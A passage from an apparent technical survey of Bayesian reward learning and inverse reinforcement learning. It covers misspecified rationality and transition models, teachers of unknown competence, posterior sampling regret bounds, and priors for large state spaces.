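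- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner picks whatever is least rewarding immediately.

The proof relies on the fact that a planner and a reward function together determine the policy. A program that describes them needs only a short addition to output the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Adding only a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to describe each absurd explanation.

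A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Behaviour that fits a person who wants R and plans fairly well also fits a person who wants −R and plans correspondingly badly. At the fork, the teacher might dislike costs and usually avoid them, or like costs and usually fail to incur them. A simplicity prior cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a robot could pick the second and do the opposite of what the teacher wants.

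Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, it must explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, since a contrived language could give the correct explanation the shortest program. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward, have short programs.

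Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. The likelihood with β is one such assumption, and it excludes the planner that seeks the worst outcome because β cannot be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong for people, whose mistakes are often systematic, and point to a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the observed behaviour.

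Once a learner accepts that assumption, the exact value of β can matter little. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly if it has unlimited data and the teacher otherwise fits the model. The wrong β scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which does not change the ranking. Changing β from 1 to 0.1 had a large effect at the fork because the robot had seen only one choice and its prior fixed the costs and the size of the penalty, so it could not rescale them.

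The assumption that the teacher always acts optimally is far more fragile. Skalse and Abate show that if the teacher departs from it in any way, the learner cannot be certain of recovering the right optimal policies.

### Small errors in the map

A wrong transition model is more serious than a wrong β, although results differ on how much harm it does. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a teacher and a learner whose worlds have different transition probabilities. Their learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the teacher did and is otherwise as random as possible. They compare it with an ideal learner that saw demonstrations from its own world, and limit the reward it can lose:

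loss ≤ γ · R_max ÷ (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest reward or penalty. The mismatch *d* is the largest sum of differences between the two worlds' next-state probabilities for any one state and action. Halving *d* halves the limit.

A three-state example shows how the loss occurs. From the start, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step and the other leads to a bad state worth −1 per step, and the run stays in whichever state it reaches. In the learner's world, both actions always work. In the teacher's world, the good action fails, say, 10 per cent of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner sees the teacher end up in the bad state in a tenth of runs, and copies this by deliberately choosing the bad action a tenth of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner's expected value falls from 9 to 7.2.

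This example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, and Viano and colleagues use it to argue that their limit is tight. But the limit here is 18, which is ten times the actual loss. It also equals the whole difference between the best and worst policies, so it would give the learner no useful information.

The remedy is to imagine an opponent that takes over a share of the learner's moves and makes the worst possible choice. In the example, if that share is 10 per cent, the learner attributes the bad outcomes to the opponent and always chooses the good action itself, which eliminates the loss.

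In tests on five grid worlds, the standard method performed worse as the teacher's world became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method performed close to a learner that knew the true rewards. However, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse when the teacher's world had little noise. The main comparison includes only the best result from four opponent strengths. A learner without a rough idea of the mismatch would have to guess which strength to use, and Viano and colleagues report that an opponent that is too weak leaves much of the original problem unsolved.

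By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the map can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the learner's transition model is wrong at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, and reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common. The same holds for an error in the discount factor.

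The reason is that some changes to the rewards cancel out on one map but not on another. Suppose an action leads to either a dry cell or a muddy one. The robot's map gives each a probability of 50 per cent, but the true figures are 51 per cent for dry and 49 per cent for muddy. Suppose also that the reward for reaching the dry cell rises by 1,000 and the reward for the muddy one falls by 1,000. On the robot's map, the action's expected reward stays the same, so no behaviour could be evidence against this change. In the real world, the change raises the action's expected reward by 20, which is more than enough to reverse the choice at the fork.

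Viano and colleagues' limit is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the limit concerns how well one policy that imitates the teacher performs in the learner's own world, while the theorem concerns whether the inferred rewards rank all policies correctly. A robot that plans with the same wrong map it used to infer the rewards will mostly reproduce the teacher's choices, because it chose the rewards to explain those choices. The error in the rewards can appear later, when the robot corrects its map or uses the rewards somewhere else.

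Skalse and Abate's theorem is also about the worst case. It shows that a learner could infer badly wrong rewards, not that it usually will. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps to explain the difference. It extends to several learners an earlier result about the whole set of reward functions that fit the data. For every reward function that fits the true map, there is one that fits the estimated map and differs from it by at most:

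γ · Σ |V(t) × [true Pr(s, a, t) − estimated Pr(s, a, t)]|, summing over next states t

A further term applies only if the learner is also wrong about which actions the teacher takes. So if the learner estimates those actions correctly and its map is nearly right, its candidates still include a nearly right reward function. But this result doesn't ensure that the learner will choose that function over one with a bonus of 1,000 for dry ground.

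The learner can make that choice using a prior over rewards, which can partly compensate for a poor map. A bell curve centred near 10 would give the bonus of 1,000 almost no probability. Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest restricting the rewards that the learner considers, but warn that the true reward must remain in the set. They offered a less strict version in 2022. Suppose there is a 95 per cent probability that the true reward lies in some "likely" set, and the learner always prefers an explanation from that set if it can find one. If the model of the teacher tolerates an error for every reward in the set, the learner is safe from that error at least 95 per cent of the time.

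Better algorithms alone are unlikely to remove these problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives which errors several models of behaviour can tolerate, and its results apply to any algorithm based on those models. It concludes that ambiguity and misspecification cannot be removed entirely, except perhaps in very narrow tasks. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends the analysis from demonstrations to learners that receive preferences and cannot fully observe their state. Part of its proof bounds how far an inexact model can distort the learner's beliefs about that state, and the bound is again proportional to the model's error.

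### The teacher's own map

A teacher can also have a wrong map. Suppose the teacher at the fork wrongly believed that a barrier blocked the short way. If the robot interpreted the teacher's choice using an accurate map, it would assume the teacher knew the short way was open and mistakenly infer a penalty for taking it. The robot needs the teacher's map to interpret the choice correctly and an accurate map to plan its own route.

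In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) try to infer the teacher's beliefs from behaviour. They first observe people on training tasks with known rewards, and look for the transition model under which their actions make the most sense. They then use it to infer what the same people want in new tasks. The method assumes that the real transition model is known, that a person's beliefs stay the same, and that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

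The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by using training tasks with known rewards. Because the robot knows what the teacher wants in these tasks, it can attribute unexpected behaviour to false beliefs instead of unusual goals. Reddy and colleagues say the method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

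Even if the robot knows the rewards, it needs more than one task to infer the teacher's map. If the teacher is trying to reach a target, the robot could explain any action by supposing the teacher expects it to lead straight there. A second task with a different target rules out this explanation, because the same action cannot lead straight to both targets.

Reddy and colleagues also use a prior that resembles a connectivity prior, but applies to the teacher's beliefs. It assumes that the teacher may confuse the effects of different actions but does not expect to reach a state that no action can reach:

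believed Pr(s, a, t) = Σ over actions b of real Pr(s, b, t) × Pr(the teacher expects a to work like b)

This works for a person who has mixed up the controls, but it would not work for a teacher who believes in a door that doesn't exist, because no real action leads through it. The robot would then need another explanation for the teacher's attempts to reach the door, perhaps that the door is the teacher's goal.

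In simulated grid worlds, both the extra tasks and the prior made the recovered beliefs more accurate. A standard reward learner inferred the wrong rewards from misguided demonstrations when it assumed the demonstrator knew the real transitions, but it could infer the right ones when it used the recovered beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The recovered beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. To assist the players, a program used these beliefs to predict where the player expected to go at each step, then chose the action most likely to get there. The experiment showed that the beliefs were useful for correcting people's controls, but it did not directly test whether the method recovers people's goals.

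Other methods infer rewards and transitions at the same time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) points out that an expert's choices depend on both, so they contain information about transitions as well as goals. Using this information can reduce the data the learner needs. But unless the learner has other evidence, a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other, as with the barrier and the penalty at the fork.

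Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a prior on how accurate the expert's map is. They find that the learned policy is more robust under a prior belief that the map is highly accurate. They confirmed this in MuJoCo, a simulator for moving bodies, and report that their algorithms outperformed the best existing methods there for learning from a fixed dataset.

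A likely reason is that the learner then treats anything the expert avoids as probably risky, so it is cautious where it has no data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' first algorithm had a similar effect, making a robot certain that an avoided bridge was blocked. This caution is useful if the expert knows the world well. But if the teacher is mistaken about a barrier, the same prior would lead the robot to accept the mistake or invent a reason for it.

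### Choosing where the teacher demonstrates

When one behaviour has several explanations, the learner can also ask to see the teacher in a different environment. The robot in the earlier example gives even odds to a barrier and, after one demonstration, a probability of 0.33 to the penalty. More demonstrations at the same fork would not help. Instead, the robot can clear the short way, make sure the teacher knows it is open, and watch one more choice. With β at 1, the probability of the penalty rises to 0.96 if the teacher still takes the long way and falls to about 0.001 if the teacher takes the short one.

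*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. Demonstrations under one set of transition probabilities leave parts of the reward function undetermined, but earlier work showed that two sufficiently different sets can resolve the ambiguity. The learner has a list of environments it can set up, such as ones with the same objects but different weights or friction. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and affect behaviour.

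After this initial phase, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the worst loss across the listed environments. This rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list, although a longer list can make the initial phase longer. In experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that transferred equally well.

This approach depends on knowing how each environment works. If a robot thought it had cleared the short way but had left a second barrier that only the teacher could see, it would become 96 per cent sure of a penalty that might not exist. The main results also assume that the teacher is noisily optimal with a known β. Villin and colleagues extend them to teachers who break this assumption, but the guarantee then includes an additional error proportional to how far the teacher is from optimal.

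## A teacher of unknown competence

A reward learner usually assumes a fixed level of rationality when interpreting a teacher's choices. It can instead treat the teacher's skill as another unknown and use the demonstrations to estimate both the environment and the teacher's reliability. If the learner also acts and receives rewards, it can test those estimates.

### Regret and posterior sampling

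A learner that uses posterior sampling draws one environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it, so it tries each option with roughly the probability it assigns to that option being the best. In one-step choice problems, known as bandits, this method is called Thompson sampling.

Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, the reward a learner misses by not acting optimally from the start:

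Bayesian regret = expected value of Σ (best achievable reward − reward received), summing over rounds

In the earlier example of the bridge (worth 0.8 if open, nothing if blocked) and the footpath (worth 0.5), each trip along the footpath adds 0.3 to the regret if the bridge is open. If the bridge is blocked, each attempt to cross it adds 0.5. The expected regret is an average over the environments in the prior, the demonstrations and the learner's random draws. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that this average can be low even if the algorithm learns slowly in some hard environments.

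### Careless and misinformed teachers

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, study a bandit learner that starts with records of a teacher's actions and the rewards they earned. A simple learner would use only the rewards. Their "informed" learner also considers why the teacher chose those actions:

weight of an environment = prior probability × Π [Pr(action, given the environment) × Pr(reward, given the action and environment)], multiplying over demonstrations

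The probability of an action depends on the teacher's competence, which has two parts. Deliberateness, β, is the rationality parameter from reward learning, and a teacher with a low β is careless. Knowledgeability, λ, describes how accurate the teacher's beliefs are. The teacher's estimate of each action's value differs from the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of 1/λ, so a teacher with a low λ is misinformed.

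The difference matters most when a teacher repeats a choice. A careless teacher decides afresh each time, so five trips along the footpath are five pieces of evidence against the bridge. A misinformed teacher may be acting on a single false belief every time. Suppose the teacher always takes the route they believe is better, and their estimate of each route's value has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the robot starts with even odds, seeing the teacher take the footpath once should raise its probability that the bridge is blocked to 69 per cent, and further repetitions should not change this. Modelling the teacher's knowledgeability can therefore keep the robot from treating a habit as overwhelming evidence.

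### How much demonstrations are worth

Hao and colleagues prove a limit on the informed learner's regret. They assume that the actions have independent values, each with a standard bell-curve prior, and that the learner's model of the teacher is correct. The number of actions, *K*, must also be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*. The limit is:

regret ≤ √(T · n · [log n + q · log(K/q)]) + 2√(2 log K) · (T · q + 2)

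Here *n* is an upper limit on the expected number of different actions in the demonstrations, and *q* is an upper limit on the probability that the best action is missing from them. A good teacher makes both small, so the learner has only a few actions to compare, and the best one is almost certainly among them.

With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the standard limit without demonstrations is about 152. As the teacher approaches perfect competence, the new limit falls to about 27. The square-root term falls only to about 5 in this example because of small terms in Hao and colleagues' formulas for *n* and *q*, although they say it falls to zero.

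The formula for *q* also contains a factor that grows exponentially with β ÷ λ. Making a teacher with inaccurate beliefs more deliberate eventually worsens the guarantee. Such a teacher may keep demonstrating the same wrong action and never show the best one.

*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) proves that, on average, expert data reduces a learner's uncertainty about the environment. A particular set of demonstrations could still increase that uncertainty.

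Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to tasks with several steps. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and the teacher knows the true value of every action. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per run, *T* runs and *L* demonstrated runs, the regret is at most of this order:

√(ε · H⁴ · S² · A · T) × (1 + log T)

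ε = the smaller of 1 and 2SH · [exp(−L·p²/18) + exp(−L·p/36)]

The guarantee needs two more assumptions. In every state, the best action must beat all others by at least some margin Δ. Any state that the best policy can reach at a given step must also have a probability of at least *p* of occurring then. The teacher's β must be at least:

[log 3 − log p + log(H − 1) + log(A − 1)] ÷ Δ

The proof first shows that a simple rule, copying the teacher's most common action in each state that appears often enough, would recover the best policy from the demonstrations. It then shows that posterior sampling is at most twice as likely as this rule to start with a wrong policy. This step works because the sampled policy and the true best policy have the same probability distribution given the data, which requires the learner's prior and its model of the teacher to be correct.

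The guarantee therefore applies only to very good teachers. In a task with 10 steps, two actions and *p* = 0.1, a teacher who meets the condition on β makes a mistake in fewer than 4 per cent of runs. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With 100 states, the limit does not improve until the learner has about 13,700 demonstrated runs, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 22,000.

In *Informed Posterior Sampling*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to tasks that continue indefinitely, with a teacher of unknown competence. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of time, so average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

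### A practical version

Exact updating is impractical because the teacher's choice depends on the values of actions, which depend on all the transitions that might follow. The learner can no longer update its beliefs just by adding to Dirichlet counts.

Both papers by Hao and colleagues use an approximation called Bayesian bootstrapping. Before each draw, the learner adds random noise to the rewards, gives the demonstrated actions random weights and shifts its prior by a random amount. It then finds the single explanation that best fits the altered data. Because the alterations differ each time, the results vary in roughly the same way as draws from the learner's actual beliefs would. On a small bandit problem, where Hao and colleagues could calculate those beliefs almost exactly, using the approximation instead made very little difference to regret.

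The version for longer tasks, iRLSVI, estimates action values that satisfy the Bellman equation, explain the teacher's choices and stay close to the prior. Without demonstrations, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. But because it estimates action values directly and does not use the probability of the observed transitions, there is no obvious way to add a connectivity prior.

The bandit experiments used either 5 independent actions or 20 related ones. The learner had 10 demonstrations and then acted for 1,000 rounds, and Hao and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared the informed learner with two others. One ignored the demonstrations, and the other, which was "partially informed", used the demonstrated rewards but treated the teacher's choices as random. Partial information reduced regret only slightly, whatever the teacher's quality. The informed learner had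 much lower regret, and its advantage grew with the teacher's deliberateness and knowledgeability. Neither problem meets all the conditions of the theorem, so the experiments suggest that the benefit doesn't require all of them.

The test of iRLSVI used Deep Sea, a task in which the learner moves down one level at each step and chooses to go left or right. Going right carries a small penalty and fails a tenth of the time. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and reaching it takes ten successful moves to the right. Even the best policy gets there in about 35 per cent of runs, and a learner that chooses at random very rarely does.

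Hao and colleagues gave the learners 242 or 1,210 demonstrated transitions, followed by 300 runs of their own, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. Learners that used the demonstrations generally had much lower regret than one that did not. Modelling the teacher's competence made little difference when β was low but a large difference when β was high.

### Too much trust and too little

The experiments show that a model of competence helps a learner benefit from a good teacher. It can also protect the learner from a bad one, as another example with the bridge shows. Suppose the bridge is open and the teacher picks a route at random. The teacher then has a 19 per cent chance of taking the footpath at least four times out of five. The table shows the probability that the robot would then assign to the bridge being blocked, starting from even odds.

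| Robot's assumption | Footpath 4 times in 5 | Footpath 5 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses at random (β = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Teacher is skilled (β = 10) | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| Even odds of either | 55% | 97% |

If the robot wrongly assumes that the teacher is skilled, four trips along the footpath are enough to keep it off the bridge for about 1,350 runs on average. It loses 0.3 on each run, or about 400 in total. Underestimating a teacher does much less harm here. If the bridge is blocked and the robot ignores a skilled teacher's warning, it loses 0.5 on one attempt to cross and does not try again. The balance would change if a failed attempt could destroy the robot.

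A robot that is unsure of the teacher's skill can take the one trip over the bridge as a sign of carelessness and discount the other four trips. It has more trouble with a teacher who always takes the footpath, because consistency looks like skill. Even so, it would try the bridge about once in 33 runs, whereas a robot certain of the teacher's skill would try it once in millions of runs.

The papers' tests cover only part of this range. In the bandit experiments, the teacher's β was 10 and the learner assumed values from 1 to 20. Hao and colleagues also gave the learner a wrong λ and, in another test, a teacher whose mistakes followed a different pattern. The informed learner beat both baselines in every case, although larger errors in β or λ reduced its advantage. In Deep Sea, the teacher's β was 5, and the learner's results changed little as long as its assumed value was of the right order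 of magnitude. Assuming a value that was far too low caused a large loss, especially with few demonstrations, because the learner ignored the information in the teacher's choices. The teacher's choices were informative in all these tests, so the results do not show what happens when a learner mistakes a random teacher for a skilled one.

Similar methods learn from people who compare options instead of demonstrating them. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) reports that its learner also beat the baselines when it was given the wrong competence values. The main algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) still must be given the rater's competence in advance.

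A learner can estimate β by finding the value that best explains the teacher's choices, given an initial estimate of the rewards. Alternatively, it can measure how varied the teacher's actions are and assume that less variety means more skill. In the bandit experiments, both methods led to much lower regret than ignoring the demonstrations, although the first worked poorly for highly deliberate teachers.

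Under the variety measure, a teacher who always takes the footpath out of habit would wrongly appear perfectly deliberate. Hao and colleagues also suggest using this measure for longer tasks by pooling the actions from all states. A skilled driver who turns left and right equally often could then look like one who turns at random. This problem would not show up in Deep Sea, because the route to the large reward always goes right.

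Knowledgeability is even harder to estimate. Each teacher has one set of beliefs about one environment, so even a learner that knew both exactly would have only one comparison for judging how wrong such teachers tend to be. So the learner has to assume a value for λ, and its protection against a confident but misinformed teacher depends on that assumption.

A teacher's competence may also vary between states. Hao and colleagues define a separate β for each state, but their theorem and experiments use the same value everywhere. If a teacher is careful on open ground but careless at the bridge, a single β would be too high at the bridge, where the robot should trust the teacher least.

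### Estimating skill from several teachers

With demonstrations from several people, a learner can compare them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose ILEED, which learns a policy and each teacher's skill at the same time. It needs to know who gave each demonstration, but not how good they are. For a choice among *A* actions, it assumes:

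Pr(teacher takes an action) = ρ × Pr(best policy takes it) + (1 − ρ) ÷ A

A teacher's expertise ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by state. ILEED represents each state by the skills it requires and each teacher by their ability in those skills, so it can learn to wash up from one teacher and to vacuum from another.

The same behaviour can fit several combinations of policy and expertise. If every teacher takes the footpath 70 per cent of the time, they may all be experts and the best policy may be to mix the routes in that proportion. Or the best policy may be to always take the footpath, and each teacher may have an expertise of 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues show that ILEED can rule out such alternatives if the skills each state requires are given in advance and overlap enough between states. Ruling them out is easier with more teachers.

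In one grid-world test, nine of ten simulated teachers acted almost entirely at random and the other was nearly perfect. On a task with obstacles, ILEED earned 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. With 300 demonstrations of a robot task by six people, ILEED and the strongest form of cloning both succeeded 78 per cent of the time. With only the demonstrations from the worst two people, ILEED succeeded 47 per cent of the time and cloning 39 per cent. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the correct order of skill from their moves alone.

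A separate test varied competence between states. Each of three teachers was an expert at one of three tasks and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best teacher scored 0.44. But when all three teachers were experts at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94, so estimating expertise can slightly lower the score when all the teachers are reliable.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) applies the same idea to inferring rewards instead of a policy. It separates a teacher's precision from their accuracy, much as Hao and colleagues separate deliberateness from knowledgeability. In one comparison, its policies performed 30 per cent better on average than those from a standard reward learner. *REALM* (2026) adapts ILEED's formula to training language models on labels from annotators of unknown skill.

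ILEED treats all bad behaviour as random, which makes it vulnerable to teachers who are consistently wrong. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested it on six simulated teachers who mixed actions from a well-trained policy with actions from a weaker one. On a task with a four-legged walker, the well-trained policy scored about 6,770 and the weaker one about 1,270. When the proportion of actions taken from the well-trained policy ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across the teachers, ILEED scored only 1,430, close to behavioural cloning's 1,340.

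The paper's own method, LEOS-IL, earned 6,080. It trains a classifier to predict which teacher produced each action, then uses the differences between teachers to sort actions into two groups and estimate each teacher's share of good ones. The data alone cannot show which group is good, so an expert must check at least one example. The learner then practises in the simulator, using the scores as rewards and revising them as it goes. ILEED did not practise in the simulator, but other methods that did earned at most 1,740.

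LEOS-IL tends to overestimate poor teachers. On the walking task, when only 5 to 15 per cent of the teachers' actions were good, it initially estimated 15 to 25 per cent, and nearly half of the actions it labelled good were not. Later revision corrected almost all of these errors, but Pan and colleagues had set the share of actions to keep at 10 per cent, the true average, which a real user might not know. The reward hardly changed when they kept 5 per cent, but fell from 5,930 to 1,760 when they kept 20 per cent. As in the bridge example, trusting the teachers too much did far more harm than trusting them too little.

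### A bad teacher or an unusual environment

If all the teachers avoid the bridge, they may share a habit or the bridge may be blocked. ILEED would rate the footpath as best because it assumes that mistakes are random, and so treats consistent behaviour as skilled. LEOS-IL can detect a consistent mistake only if some teachers make it more often than others. It also assumes that all the teachers draw on the same good and bad behaviour. If the bridge was open for some teachers and blocked for others, LEOS-IL could treat a sensible detour as a lack of skill.

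When a teacher's competence is unknown, a robot's own experience can help it judge the demonstrations. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues use this experience to sort demonstrations of mixed quality. They point out that even people can find it hard to spot the unreliable strategies.

Posterior sampling leads the robot to seek that evidence by making it sometimes act as if the teachers were wrong. This requires the robot to consider it possible that the bridge is open and that competent-looking teachers would avoid it anyway. If the robot's prior over environments gives an open bridge zero probability, it will never try to cross, however little it trusts its teachers.

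## Writing a prior for a large state space

Price and Boutilier tested their learners on grids of at most 25 by 25 cells, where a designer could check which moves were possible. Real tasks can have millions of states. At that scale, a learner whose prior allows every transition learns very little from experience, but a prior that allows only a few can be wrong about states the designer never thought to check.

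### How a flat prior dilutes experience

A 10 by 10 grid with four actions needs 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 transition counts if any cell may follow any other. If a move can lead only to the current cell or one of its eight neighbours, the grid needs at most 3,600. Planning also takes less computation. Price and Boutilier note that the time to update all the values once grows with the square of the number of states. With at most nine successors per move, it grows only in proportion to the number of states.

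The flat prior also dilutes the robot's experience more as the number of states grows. If every allowed successor starts with a count of 1 and a move leads to the same cell ten times out of ten, that cell's estimated probability is 0.58 with nine successors, 0.10 with 100, and about 0.00001 with a million. The robot needs a total of 7 identical observations to reach an estimate of one half with nine successors, 98 with 100, and 999,998 with a million.

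This dilution can make a poor teacher's route look like the only good one. In an invented example, a robot can reach its charger in two moves through a doorway, but its teacher always takes a 30-move route around the building. The charger is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the true value of the doorway route is 0.90 and that of the teacher's route is 0.21. The robot has made each doorway move ten times without a failure and has not tried any other action. It estimates the teacher's moves from simple frequencies, so the prior dilutes only the robot's own experience.

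| Cells | Counts if any cell may follow | Counts with nine successors (at most) | Doorway move's probability, flat prior | Doorway route's value, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 36,000 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 400 million | 360,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 trillion | 36 million | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

With a prior limited to nine successors, the robot values the doorway route at 0.30 or more on a floor of any size, so it ignores the teacher's detour. With a flat prior and 1,000 cells or more, the robot values the teacher's route above any alternative, so it copies the detour.

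On the floor of 100 cells, the flat prior causes the opposite error. Under this prior, any untried action might move the robot close to the charger, so the robot values untried actions at about 0.53 and experiments instead of following even a good teacher.

The teacher's route can also lose its value if, as in the islands experiment, the learner starts its count of the teacher's moves from the same prior as its count of its own moves. With a million cells and a flat prior, 1,000 demonstrations would give each of the teacher's moves a probability of only 0.001, so no route would look worth taking.

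### What a compact map leaves out

The nine-neighbour rule works for an open floor, but most large state spaces are large because they include more than position. If the 10 by 10 grid has 13 doors, each open or closed, it has 819,200 states. The designer must specify which doors can change in one step, what changes them and which moves they block.

Price and Boutilier point out that specifying a task's dynamics in detail can place an undue burden on the designer, and that reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the learner discover them. A precise connectivity prior brings back part of the burden, and there are many ways to get it wrong:

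- **Shortcuts.** A lift connects cells that are far apart on the map.
- **One-way moves.** A robot can roll off a ledge but not climb back. A prior that treats every move as reversible would be wrong here.
- **Hidden variables.** If a door is locked at night and the robot cannot tell the time, its counts may settle on a 50 per cent chance of getting through, which is wrong both by day and by night.
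- **Unlisted states.** A designer who lists only positions has no state for a robot that has fallen over.

Continuous states and images cause a different problem, because the learner may never see the same state twice. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels can take about 10^9,864 different values, so almost every count would stay at zero. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses Dirichlet counts for discrete states but replaces them in continuous environments. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead trains several neural networks to predict transitions, gives each the same initial probability, and raises the probability of those that predict new observations well:

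new weight of network i = old weight × probability it gave to the observed next state and reward

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. This learner can only choose among the networks it has. If none of them predicts that the lift will work, observing the lift will shift weight towards whichever network is least wrong.

When a prior excludes a real transition, no demonstration can teach it. Suppose a teacher rides the lift every day, but the robot's prior gives that move zero probability. Unless the robot can attribute the rides to abilities it lacks, its posterior is undefined. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) allow a learner in this position to adopt any beliefs, and suggest returning to the prior as a default. The robot would then lose everything it had learned and still give the lift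 ride zero probability.

### Expecting few successors without naming them

A designer may know that each move has only a few possible results without knowing which ones. Friedman and Singer turn this knowledge into a prior in *Efficient Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Large Discrete Domains* (1998). Dearden, Friedman and Andre's sparse prior for reinforcement learning uses the same idea.

The learner starts with a probability for each possible number of successors, *k*, and treats all sets of the same size as equally likely. For each *k*, it makes an ordinary Dirichlet estimate, and then it averages the estimates:

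expected probability of a successor already seen = Σ Pr(k | data) × (n + α) ÷ (N + k·α), summing over k

Here *n* is the number of times this successor occurred, *N* is the total number of observations, and α is the imaginary count for each feasible successor. The learner updates its beliefs about *k* by giving each value this weight, where *m* is the number of different successors seen so far and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions:

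weight of k = Pr(k) × k! ÷ (k − m)! × Γ(k·α) ÷ Γ(k·α + N)

Suppose α is 1 and every *k* is equally likely at first. After ten identical observations, the probability is 80 per cent that the move has only one possible result, 15 per cent that it has two and 4 per cent that it has three. Ten identical observations would be very unlikely if the move had nine equally likely results. The estimated probability of the observed successor is 0.98, whether there are 100 cells or a million. The doorway route in the earlier example would be worth at least 0.86, close to its true value.

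This prior also lets the robot learn about a move that the designer overlooked. With a million cells, a successor that has not occurred in the first ten tries has a probability of about 0.00000002. If it occurs on the eleventh, its probability rises to about 15 per cent, so a single ride in the lift would be enough for the robot to treat the lift as a real possibility. For the same reason, the robot can be misled if it wrongly counts a teacher's move as one of its own.

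Friedman and Singer tested the prior on text rather than on a reinforcement learner. They trained models on about 170 megabytes of assorted files to predict each character from the one before, and tested them on another 35 megabytes. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely characters that would give the same uncertainty, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Characters seen before in that context | New characters | All |
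|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate based on the number of different characters seen | 28.19 | 141.7 | 28.20 |
| Approximate Good–Turing estimate | 28.15 | 802.7 | 28.19 |
| Sparse prior (polynomial version) | 27.97 | 3,812.9 | 28.02 |
| Sparse prior (exponential version) | 27.97 | 3,913.1 | 28.03 |

The sparse priors had the best overall scores because new characters were rare. But their scores on new characters were far worse than a random guess among all 256 characters, which would score 256. Friedman and Singer describe this as sacrificing rare events for accuracy on common ones. A robot that makes the same tradeoff will predict familiar moves well but have little reason to look for a shortcut it has never seen, so a teacher who uses the shortcut would be especially valuable.

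Friedman and Singer name reinforcement learning as a promising use for their method, since each state usually leads to only a small fraction of all states. But their prior gives equal weight to all sets of next states of the same size, so it makes a jump across the building as likely as a step to the next cell. A designer who knows the floor plan could give sets of nearby cells more weight without ruling out the others.

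### Letting states share evidence

Another way to learn from limited experience is to assume that many states work alike. If the floor is the same everywhere, a slip in one cell is evidence about how likely a slip is in every other cell.

In *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012; first published in 2009), Asmuth, Li and colleagues tested such assumptions with a learner called BOSS. BOSS draws several environments from its beliefs and plans as though it could use the most favourable one in each state. It draws a new set whenever it has tried an action in a particular state a fixed number of times.

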